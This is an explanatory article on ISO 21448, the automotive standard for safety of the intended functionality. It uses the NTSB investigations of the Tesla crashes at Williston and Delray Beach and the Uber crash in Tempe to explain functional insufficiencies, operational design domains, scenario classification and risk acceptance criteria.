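# Safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448) and the problem of unknown unsafe scenarios

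## Harm without a fault: what the standard covers and how it sorts scenarios

ISO 21448 is an international road vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap or error in the specification, or a limit on what the sensors and software can do, so a vehicle can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. The standard applies mostly to driver assistance and automated driving. It gives developers a procedure for finding the situations in which a working system becomes dangerous, reducing the risk in them, and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Much of the difficulty is that this argument has to cover situations nobody on the project has thought of.

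### Williston and Delray Beach

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 miles per hour in a 65 mph zone. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car struck the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. These facts come from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

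The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for the combination of automatic steering within the lane and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. This is Level 2 on SAE International's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated.

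Investigators examined the powertrain, steering, brakes and suspension and found no anomaly that could have affected the crash. The car's recorded data contained no sign that its system had identified the truck, and the NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its own defect investigation in January 2017, having found neither a defect nor any incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked about emergency braking indicated that it had designed the feature, in cars up to model year 2016, to brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes tested alongside it responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

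So the car worked as designed, and a man died. The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield as the first cause and the car driver's inattention, due to overreliance on the automation, as the second. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long.

Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car again failed to brake or give a warning. It went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver was killed. According to the NTSB's January 2020 report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla said it had not designed the collision warning or emergency braking to activate for crossing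 traffic. The owner's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and the five miles of road around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. The software nevertheless let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

By then everyone with a say in the design had reason to know about this scenario. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The agency rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, but Tesla never officially replied. In correspondence about a different crash, Tesla said that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use.

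After the Williston crash, Tesla had changed the timing of its warnings to drivers who take their hands off the wheel. At 69 miles per hour, the first warning now came after about 25 seconds. The driver at Delray Beach had switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, so he could not have received a warning in time.

It is harder to settle whether the Williston crash counts as an unforeseen scenario. NHTSA had been developing test methods for emergency braking since 2007 and had failed to validate tests for collisions with vehicles crossing straight over or turning left across the path, so this limit on the braking was known in the industry. The investigation does not establish whether Tesla, before May 2016, had considered that limit in combination with a driver who left the car to drive itself for minutes at a time on a road with cross traffic. The warnings in Tesla's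 manual suggest that it had considered at least parts of this combination.

### From insufficiency to harm

ISO describes this kind of harm as a chain of cause and effect. The facts that the NTSB's investigators collected fit ISO's terms well enough to show what each one means, though the investigators did not use those terms.

The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, which ISO divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or wrong specification that contributes to danger. At Williston, the emergency braking was designed for slower, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. Its specification did not cover a truck crossing the road, though the car let its driver use Autopilot on roads where trucks do cross. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability. Delray Beach seems to have involved one of these as well. By Tesla's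 account, the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and its output never matched the radar's.

An insufficiency can exist in a car for the car's whole life without hurting anyone. To cause harm, it needs a triggering condition, which ISO defines as a specific condition of a scenario that acts as "an initiator for a subsequent system reaction". A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. Here the triggering condition was the side of a semitrailer across the lane. Some engineers use "triggering condition" more narrowly. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a definition that includes only conditions outside the vehicle.

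ISO's own wording has no such limit, and its introduction counts foreseeable misuse by the driver among the possible triggers. An engineer who considers only the road will therefore miss hazards that a confused driver could trigger.

When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the vehicle, such as the camera, that element delivers a wrong or missing output to the rest of the system. ISO calls this an output insufficiency. It may or may not affect the behaviour of the whole car. Tesla's emergency braking acted only when the camera and the radar agreed, so a missing detection from either was enough to prevent braking. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method for driving systems with AI components, builds on the same step from an element's erroneous output to the vehicle's behaviour.

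Hazardous behaviour is what the whole vehicle then does, or fails to do. At Williston, the car kept travelling at 74 miles per hour towards a trailer. ISO never defines the term, as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) points out. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) tries to reconstruct a definition from the standard's text and figures, but the result is circular. It defines hazardous behaviour as behaviour that stems from a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition, both of which ISO defines by reference to hazardous behaviour. A developer can work around this by setting physical thresholds, such as how hard the car may brake without cause. But developers choose their own thresholds, so two companies could sort the same scenario differently.

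The hazard is the potential source of harm that the behaviour creates, in this case a fast car closing on an obstacle without slowing down. It becomes a hazardous event in a scenario where somebody can get hurt, and harm follows if nobody gains enough control in time. ISO calls only the hazard a "source" and treats the surrounding scenario and the lack of control as contributing factors. The same failure to recognise crossing trucks would have gone unnoticed on an empty road, and with an attentive driver it would probably have led only to hard braking.

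The inattentive driver belongs to a parallel branch of the chain. ISO illustrates this with a hypothetical Level 2 highway assistant that closely resembles the Florida cars. One insufficiency sends the car on a wrong trajectory, and another, in the camera that monitors the driver, keeps the system from detecting inattention. Each has its own triggering condition, and harm occurs only when both are triggered while the driver is inattentive. Tesla's cars monitored the driver through the turning force on the steering wheel. The NTSB judged this a poor substitute for knowing where the driver was looking, because a person can touch the wheel without watching the road.

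### The contrast with functional safety

Car makers had an elaborate safety standard, ISO 26262, long before SOTIF. It deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The chain of events it addresses begins with a fault. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines a fault as the presumed cause of a change in a system's state that may later make the system fail, that is, stop performing its intended function.

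Suppose a solder joint in a radar cracks, so the radar stops sending data and the car does not brake for the vehicle ahead. To a bystander this would look much like the Williston crash, but the remedies differ. An engineer can protect against the cracked joint by adding a backup sensor, or self-diagnosis that detects the loss of data and warns the driver. At Williston, self-diagnosis would have found no fault, and a second copy of the same sensor and software would have had the same limitation as the first. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and its methods are designed to find deviations from it, but in both Florida crashes the problem was the intended functionality itself.

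ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies, such as a bad specification, can be considered systematic faults, but it covers them in a separate standard because they require different measures. ISO 21448 adds a class of causes to those covered by ISO 26262. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that it keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety unchanged.

That class has grown with machine learning. ISO lists three typical causes: a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or conditions vary, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm. It describes all three as especially relevant to systems that learn their behaviour from data. *STEAM & MoSAFE* states that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the functional insufficiencies of AI components, whereas ISO 21448 expressly includes them.

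### Four groups of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts every relevant scenario by whether it leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer has identified it. This gives four groups, which the standard calls areas 1 to 4. Many engineers say "unsafe" scenarios where the standard now uses "hazardous". One of the examples below, a braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, comes from FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility.

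| Area | Example for emergency braking | The developer's task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known safe | The car closes on a slower vehicle in its lane and brakes in time | Keep it safe when the design changes |
| 2. Known unsafe | A truck crosses the car's path, as at Delray Beach | Evaluate the risk and change the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3. Unknown unsafe | The system takes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway, and no engineer has noticed yet | Search for such scenarios and show that their combined risk is low enough |
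| 4. Unknown safe | A trailer carries a load of a shape nobody has listed, and the car brakes correctly | None directly, though the search will turn some of these up |

An example of an unknown unsafe scenario is always a little artificial, because writing it down makes it known. A scenario counts as known if the developer knows about it, regardless of what the driver knows. The driver at Delray Beach took that road to work every day, had researched Tesla's cars for years before he bought one, and was vigilant when he used Autopilot, according to his wife, but none of this affects how the scenario should be classified. The NTSB made a related observation after Williston, that designers understand the limits of partial automation while the driving public may not.

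*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes scenarios as known or unknown at the start of the analysis, with developers moving them between areas as the work goes on. Discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. A change to the design, or a restriction on where the system can operate, may then move it to area 1. In the Delray Beach case, the company stopped after discovery, so the scenario was known but the road remained about as dangerous as before.

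ISO draws the four areas as a diagram. In their summary of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has overlooked 1,000 unsafe scenarios, each of which causes a fatal crash once every 10 billion kilometres. Together they cause one fatal crash every 10 million kilometres. A single known scenario that causes a fatal crash once every million kilometres is ten times as dangerous as all of them combined, but it would take up only a thousandth as much space on the diagram.

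Counting discovered scenarios is therefore a poor measure of progress, because a team can close hundreds of rare cases and leave a common one open. Changes to the system can also create new unsafe scenarios. If engineers make a car brake more readily for large objects across its path, it may well brake for more signs and bridges too, and some of those cases will start in area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios.

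ISO 21448 requires different evidence for the two unsafe areas. Developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, one by one or in classes. They have to rely on statistical testing for unknown scenarios, because nobody can evaluate those individually.

### What is in scope and what is not

The standard applies to functions that need situational awareness to be safe, where that awareness comes from complex sensors and processing algorithms. ISO specifically names emergency intervention systems and automation from Level 1 to Level 5. The functions must include electrical or electronic systems installed in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. Remote operation and communication with a back office are in scope where they can influence the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. Maps and signals from roadside infrastructure are also in scope if they can affect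 SOTIF.

ISO excludes the following:

- faults that ISO 26262 covers;
- cybersecurity threats, for which ISO points to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434;
- hazards that come directly from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam;
- electric shock, fire, smoke, heat, radiation, toxicity and similar hazards, unless the intended functionality directly causes them;
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse.

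ISO 21448 is not intended for existing systems, such as airbags and stability control, that have well-established design and testing methods.

The standard does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system and a driver who believes that a function is on when it is off. Of the standard's exclusions, only the one for abuse is hard to apply to the Florida crashes. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. Someone could argue that a driver who ignores both instructions is deliberately violating the intended use, which would put the Williston crash outside the standard.

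The NTSB could not determine why the driver in the Williston crash was inattentive, and it left open whether he knew of the manual's guidance. It cited research showing that people are bad at passively monitoring automation, which makes inattention a highly foreseeable form of misuse. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, added in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual, and that Highway 27A is arguably a highway, so even a careful reader might have thought Autopilot suitable there. In any case, no manufacturer could call this pattern of use unforeseeable after the crash.

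### Editions

ISO (2019) first published this material as ISO/PAS 21448, a publicly available specification, which is a type of document that can precede a full standard. The specification used the term "triggering events" for what the current text calls "triggering conditions". When ISO replaced it with the full standard in June 2022, it extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify the hazard model, and added a clause on what happens after the vehicle reaches its users.

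ISO is preparing a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. According to ISO's catalogue entry, the study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026, an early stage with several rounds of comment and voting still to follow. The scope in that entry repeats the 2022 wording, though the committee may just not have rewritten it yet. The 2022 text remains in force until the new edition appears.

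### The order of work

The requirements of the 2022 standard fill nine clauses, which take up fewer than 40 of its 181 pages. Most of the rest consists of annexes with guidance and examples. To claim compliance, a developer has to achieve the objectives of each clause and document the proof. The work runs in this order:

- Clause 5: specify the function and design the system.
- Clause 6: identify the hazards, evaluate their risk and set acceptance criteria, the levels of remaining risk that count as reasonable.
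- Clause 7: look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.
- Clause 8: modify the function where the risk is too high.
- Clause 9: plan the verification and validation.
- Clause 10: evaluate the known scenarios.
- Clause 11: evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios.
- Clause 12: judge whether the whole argument holds and recommend for or against release.
- Clause 13: monitor the vehicles in use.

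The sequence loops back in several places. Every modification under clause 8 changes the specification, so the developer has to update the documents from clause 5 and repeat any analysis that depended on them. Poor results under clause 10 or 11 lead to further modification. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that even after release, the developer may have to reopen the risk evaluation if monitoring reveals a hazard or triggering condition that the earlier work missed, or if traffic rules or other assumptions change.

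## Specifying the function and the conditions it may operate in

Clause 5 requires developers to start by describing what the vehicle should do, because they judge every later result in the SOTIF work against that description. The specification that preceded the full standard lists the contents of this description in two parts (ISO, 2019).

The first part describes the function: its goals, when it switches on and off, how much authority it has over the car's motion, and how it interacts with the driver, passengers, pedestrians, other road users, the environment and the road infrastructure. The second part describes the sensors, controllers and actuators that carry out the function, and the assumptions about the data that pass between them. It also covers known limitations and their countermeasures, warnings to the driver, and the plan for reducing the function when it cannot work fully.

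ISO gives special attention to one limitation, where a subsystem reports a wrong value with high confidence. Designers can make the rest of the system ignore uncertain readings, but this does not filter out confident errors. Examples include a wrong classification, a wrong track and a "ghost", which is a detected object that does not exist. Suppliers hold much of the knowledge about such limitations, so ISO expects the car maker and every tier of supplier to look for them together.

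The 2022 edition defines two terms that the 2019 edition did not. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system should work. ISO defines driving policy as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" of the vehicle. A driving policy might set how much room the car leaves a cyclist, or whether it slows down for someone standing on the median.

A developer cannot tell from a list of headings whether the text under them is complete, so industry has produced checklists to help. EUCAR (2022), the European car makers' research council, published a code of practice for automated driving with 155 main questions on 22 topics, including customer expectations, mixed traffic and ethics. A team can use such a list to find things it forgot that another team remembered, but not things that every team missed.

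### Building a domain from attributes

An ODD can limit where and when the system operates, the environment around it, and the state of the system itself, such as its speed or sensing capability. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes for specifying these limits. The developer works through the hierarchy and records which values of each attribute the system can handle.

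Uber's limits for its automated test vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, are an example of specified operating conditions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which investigates a death discussed below, describes them.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Designated routes that Uber had mapped | Everywhere else |
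| Road type | Urban and rural roads | Highways |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Anything faster |
| Weather | Most conditions | Heavy rain and snow |
| Road surface | Most conditions, dry or wet | Accumulated snow |
| Light | Day, twilight and night | Nothing |
| Other road users | No limit listed | Nothing listed |

Even a short list of attributes produces many combinations. Ten attributes with five values each, such as five kinds of road and five levels of rain, give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Driving for one minute in each would take more than 18 years around the clock. An eleventh attribute with five values would raise that to about 93 years.

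The developer does not need to test all 9.8 million combinations, because some cannot occur and many of the others make no difference to the car. But the count does not include the different scenarios possible under each combination of conditions, such as a pedestrian waiting, walking, running or turning back. It also omits any attribute the developer never thought to list.

Restricting the domain quickly reduces the number of combinations. If the developer permits only three of the five values for each attribute, 3^10 = 59,049 combinations remain, or 0.6% of the original total. This makes it much easier to argue that the function is safe, and developers often narrow a domain later to address a hazard found in testing. Narrowing the domain also makes the function less useful. A shuttle that runs on one loop in dry daylight can't serve people who live off the loop or travel home after dark.

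A car with a narrow domain is also likely to reach its limits more often. If it is restricted to dry roads, it has to detect a rain shower and respond, whereas a car designed for rain can keep driving. Excluding rare conditions may also remove most of the combinations of conditions while barely changing the risk, if most of the driving and most of the danger are on ordinary roads in ordinary weather. Of the SAE levels of automation, only Level 5 has an unlimited domain. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is in a similar position.

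### Leaving the domain

When a car reaches the limit of its domain, the driver has to respond at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 this falls to a user who has to be ready to take over, and at Level 4 to the system itself. ISO calls the response a fallback. It either continues the driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a state, such as being stopped on the shoulder, that lowers the risk when the car cannot finish its trip.

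The edge of a map is an easy limit for software to enforce. Uber's software constantly matched sensor readings to the stored map to verify the car's position, and it would engage only on a mapped route. Before the car left the route, the software alerted the operator to take over. If the operator did not respond, it gave a second alert and gradually slowed the car. Uber left the other limits, such as the one on heavy rain, for its operators to enforce.

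Those other limits are harder to automate. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami School of Law argue that recognising an exit from the domain is even harder than stopping safely after one. A component that learned its behaviour from training data has particular trouble with safety-relevant features missing from that data. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It also raises no alarm, because nobody defined yellow clothing as a boundary of the domain.

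ISO 34503 does not fill this gap, because its final draft excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes. A developer could specify permissible rainfall correctly and still have no means of measuring it on the road.

A car that fails to detect that it has left its operational design domain will keep driving as if nothing had changed. The incidents Koopman and Widen collected include a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and others that dragged power lines and emergency tape down the street. These may not all have been failures to detect the edge of a domain, but they show what such a failure would look like.

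Stopping can also cause trouble, because a stationary car may pose minimal risk to its passengers and still block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile network and left robotaxis stranded on a street unrelated to the event.

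A car can also leave its domain without warning, as when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny. It is then outside its domain while it looks for a place to stop, so the developer has to specify some behaviour for conditions in which the system was not meant to drive.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed a woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. An operator was supervising the system from the driver's seat. The car was on a mapped route and a dry road, travelling at no more than 45 mph, and Uber permitted testing at night. The car was therefore inside its domain on every attribute in the table above, and detecting the domain's edge perfectly would not have helped.

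The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. To stop from 44 mph in that distance, a car needs a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly a quarter of the 7 m/s² that Uber's software could command. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did with the remaining time:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
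|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
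| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The slight loss of speed before the last second was for a right turn planned at the next intersection.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane, the usual goal was to follow that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. This happened repeatedly as the woman walked across the road. When the software kept one classification long enough to build up a new record of her positions, it predicted that she would move along the road with the traffic.

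According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her observed speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. In ISO's terms, the missing goal and the rule about discarding positions look like insufficiencies of specification, the unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency, and both were necessary for the accident to happen.

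Uber's braking rules made things worse. At 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping short of the pedestrian would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Uber defined any situation that called for more than 7 m/s², or for a very abrupt change in braking, as an emergency. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. This delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. If the software could not avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not allowed to brake fully just to soften the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

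Another gap concerned the car's other functions, which the specification should also cover. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one set of commands over another. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

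Uber knew that people crossed the road mid-block. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians there, and the company trained operators to expect jaywalkers. In effect, it made the operator, rather than the software, responsible for handling them. In the three minutes before the impact, the operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, 23 times. She last looked up only about a second before the impact.

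The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The specification gap therefore does not explain the death on its own, but it meant that avoiding the crash depended on one person's attention during a monotonous task. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

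Uber's narrow operating domain did not prevent the crash. The company had mapped the curbs, signs, signals and buildings along an 11.2-mile loop, which is about as narrow as a domain on public roads gets. A developer can keep a car off snowy roads but can't control who else uses the roads it does drive on, so the specification has to account for whatever those people do.

### "Intended" and "specified"

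ISO defines intended functionality as "specified functionality" and notes that "designed" in the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) also means "specified". By this definition, Uber's car was performing its intended functionality when it held off braking.

The objection to this usage is that it merges what society wants, what the engineers intend and what they write down. The Tempe crash probably shows a gap between what the engineers intended and what they wrote. The company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, so its engineers can hardly have intended the software to treat one as a bicycle staying in the next lane, but their rules had that effect.

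Koopman and Widen describe a recall that shows a gap between what engineers mean a car to do and what society expects of it. A manufacturer had programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, in violation of traffic law. The cars did what the engineers had written and, as far as anyone can tell, what they had meant. If "intended" covers what the engineers wrote, what they meant and what society expects, a team that has checked the car against its specification may believe it has checked everything.

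Koopman and Widen want to redefine safety. They think ISO's approach presumes that developers can make a specification complete enough before release, and they doubt this is possible for a car on open roads. They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints that come from everyone the system affects. Sufficiently low overall risk would be one constraint, alongside legal and ethical ones. Losses would include damage to property and the environment, and harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen would also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from its definition, so that a developer could no longer leave out what happens when the car leaves its operating domain.

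One of their hypothetical examples shows what the extra constraints are for. Suppose automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. With invented numbers, 1,000 deaths including 200 pedestrians might become 500 including 400 pedestrians. This is a great success if only the total counts, but many people would reject it, and a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule it out.

There are good reasons for the standard's choice of words. Engineers can only test a car against written requirements, so the standard needs a written reference point. A specification can still be wrong under this definition, and the standard counts a bad one as a functional insufficiency. In a note, ISO extends this to derived requirements that many companies would not call part of the specification. The Tempe design could therefore be insufficient even if it was intended in the standard's sense.

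*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* gives a similar example in which ice falls from a truck and the specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate. ISO accounts for society's wishes by defining unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts". It also concedes in a note that the intended behaviour might not match what the driver expects.

These answers hold up well for Tempe. A pedestrian's death is harm under any of the definitions, and Koopman and Widen's version would not have supplied the missing rule. Their case is stronger for the blocked fire engine. ISO's definition of harm covers only injury and damage to people's health, and a car stopped in the road does not seem to cause either. A defender could reply that a delayed ambulance does damage somebody's health. Koopman and Widen expect companies concerned mainly with compliance to choose whichever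 reading costs them least. This is plausible, but they argue from incentives and offer no data on how companies read the standard.

Koopman and Widen's own proposal places a different burden on developers, who would have to identify everyone the system might affect and turn their demands into constraints. Such a list has no natural end. Koopman and Widen accept that designers cannot fully assess every such risk before release, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion. They leave open who would decide when one group's constraint conflicts with another's.

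## Naming the hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

Once the function is specified, clause 6 requires the developer to work out how the vehicle could hurt someone and how much of that risk is acceptable. The developer starts with behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as braking hard for no reason or failing to brake for an obstacle, and lists the hazards each could create. The developer does not yet need to know which sensor or algorithm might cause the behaviour.

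Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how the developer then screens each behaviour. The developer can drop a behaviour from the analysis if, for every hazard it creates, the people involved can generally control the hazard or the hazard would cause no harm. Otherwise, the behaviour stays in the analysis and needs an acceptance criterion.

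Unintended braking remains in the analysis because a driver close behind generally cannot avoid a car that stops without cause, and the collision may injure people. A parking assistant that stops a metre short of the wall at walking pace would probably not need further analysis.

ISO 21448 does not limit this analysis to the operational design domain. The developer of a highway driving system therefore has to consider how the system would behave on a road with cross traffic, where both Florida drivers used Autopilot.

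### Yes or no instead of grades

The screening uses simplified ideas from ISO 26262, the standard for faults. Under ISO 26262, the developer grades each hazard on three scales and combines the grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the developer must guard against the hazard.

| Factor | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 screening |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0 to S3 | No harm, or some |
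| Exposure to situations where the hazard matters | E0 to E4 | Left out |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0 to C3 | Controllable in general, or not |
| Result | An integrity level | Acceptance criterion needed, or not |

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Lina Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center object that ISO gives no reason for dropping exposure or for reducing the other two factors to yes-or-no ratings. They think this can be seen as a step backwards from ISO 26262.

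If a car cannot detect a fallen tree at night, the harm would be severe but the situation is rare. The rarity would lower the hazard's grade under ISO 26262, but it makes no difference at this step under ISO 21448. This is cautious, because a developer cannot dismiss a hazard by guessing that it will seldom matter. The drawback is that the fallen tree and unintended braking are assessed the same way, though one may occur thousands of times as often as the other.

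ISO lets developers account for exposure when they plan the validation, so leaving it out earlier mostly affects what a team works on first. Some teams keep the grades anyway. *STEAM & MoSAFE*, for example, applies all three scales to SOTIF hazards and estimates severity from the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, which crash statistics link to injuries.

The definition of controllability that ISO 21448 inherits counts the reactions of people, including those outside the vehicle. It is awkward to apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver. Putze and colleagues would also count the system's reactions.

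### Repairing the definitions

Putze and colleagues found problems in most of the terms a developer needs for clause 6. The most serious is the circular definition of hazardous behaviour, because the definition of SOTIF depends on it.

| Term | Problem in the standard | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Depends on "hazardous behaviour", which has no definition | Any potential source of harm |
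| Hazardous behaviour | The text and figures yield only a circular definition | Behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard |
| Hazardous event | Either a moment in time or a combination of hazard and situation, depending on which of the two standards the reader consults | An event that combines a hazard with a scenario in which it can cause harm |
| Scenario | Relies on "situation", which has no definition | The original research definition, which does not use that word |
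| Exposure | The inherited definition covers only failures | The same idea, tied to hazardous behaviour |
| Occurrence | A factor in ISO's risk diagram, with no formal definition | The probability of meeting a triggering condition in operation |

The repairs remove the circularity by starting from harm and working backwards. But the new definition of hazardous behaviour is very broad. It covers driving past a school at 30 mph, because that can lead to a hazard, so a developer would still need physical thresholds to decide which behaviours to analyse. Putze and colleagues concede that making the terms consistent does not necessarily make them useful.

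They also found a flaw in the screening questions. A hazard is by definition something that can cause harm, so strictly speaking no hazard could pass the severity question as harmless. The controllability wording, "controllable in general", is looser and allows for a few cases that end badly. They suggest matching it with "no harm in general" for severity.

The word "criterion" is also ambiguous, which matters more in practice. ISO defines an acceptance criterion in terms of risk, and risk in terms of harm to people, but it also applies "criterion" to behaviours, hazards and hazardous events. One per million kilometres is a lenient limit for deaths but a strict one for unnecessary braking, so a developer who states a limit also has to state what is being counted.

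Clause 6 of ISO 21448 permits purely qualitative criteria for acceptable risk, although its examples are quantitative. By contrast, civil aviation guidance sets a numerical limit of less than one in a billion per flight hour for failure conditions it classes as catastrophic.

### Four ways to justify a limit

ISO lists four rationales for an acceptance criterion and allows others. Two of the four do not compare the automated function's risk with that of a competent human driver or the system it replaces, so *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) overstates what they do when it describes all four as ensuring that the function is no riskier than that driver or system.

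**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)**, the main criterion in the United Kingdom, requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until further measures are no longer feasible at a reasonable cost. It sets no fixed numerical limit, and the acceptable level of risk changes when a better sensor becomes cheap.

**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** takes the lowest death rate of any age group and requires that a new technology add very little to it. This protects each individual, regardless of total traffic.

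**Globalement au moins aussi bon (GAMAB)**, French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with existing ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) uses similar reasoning for fully automated vehicles, which must be free of unreasonable risk compared with "comparable transport services". A note in the regulation suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers may choose another metric if they can justify it.

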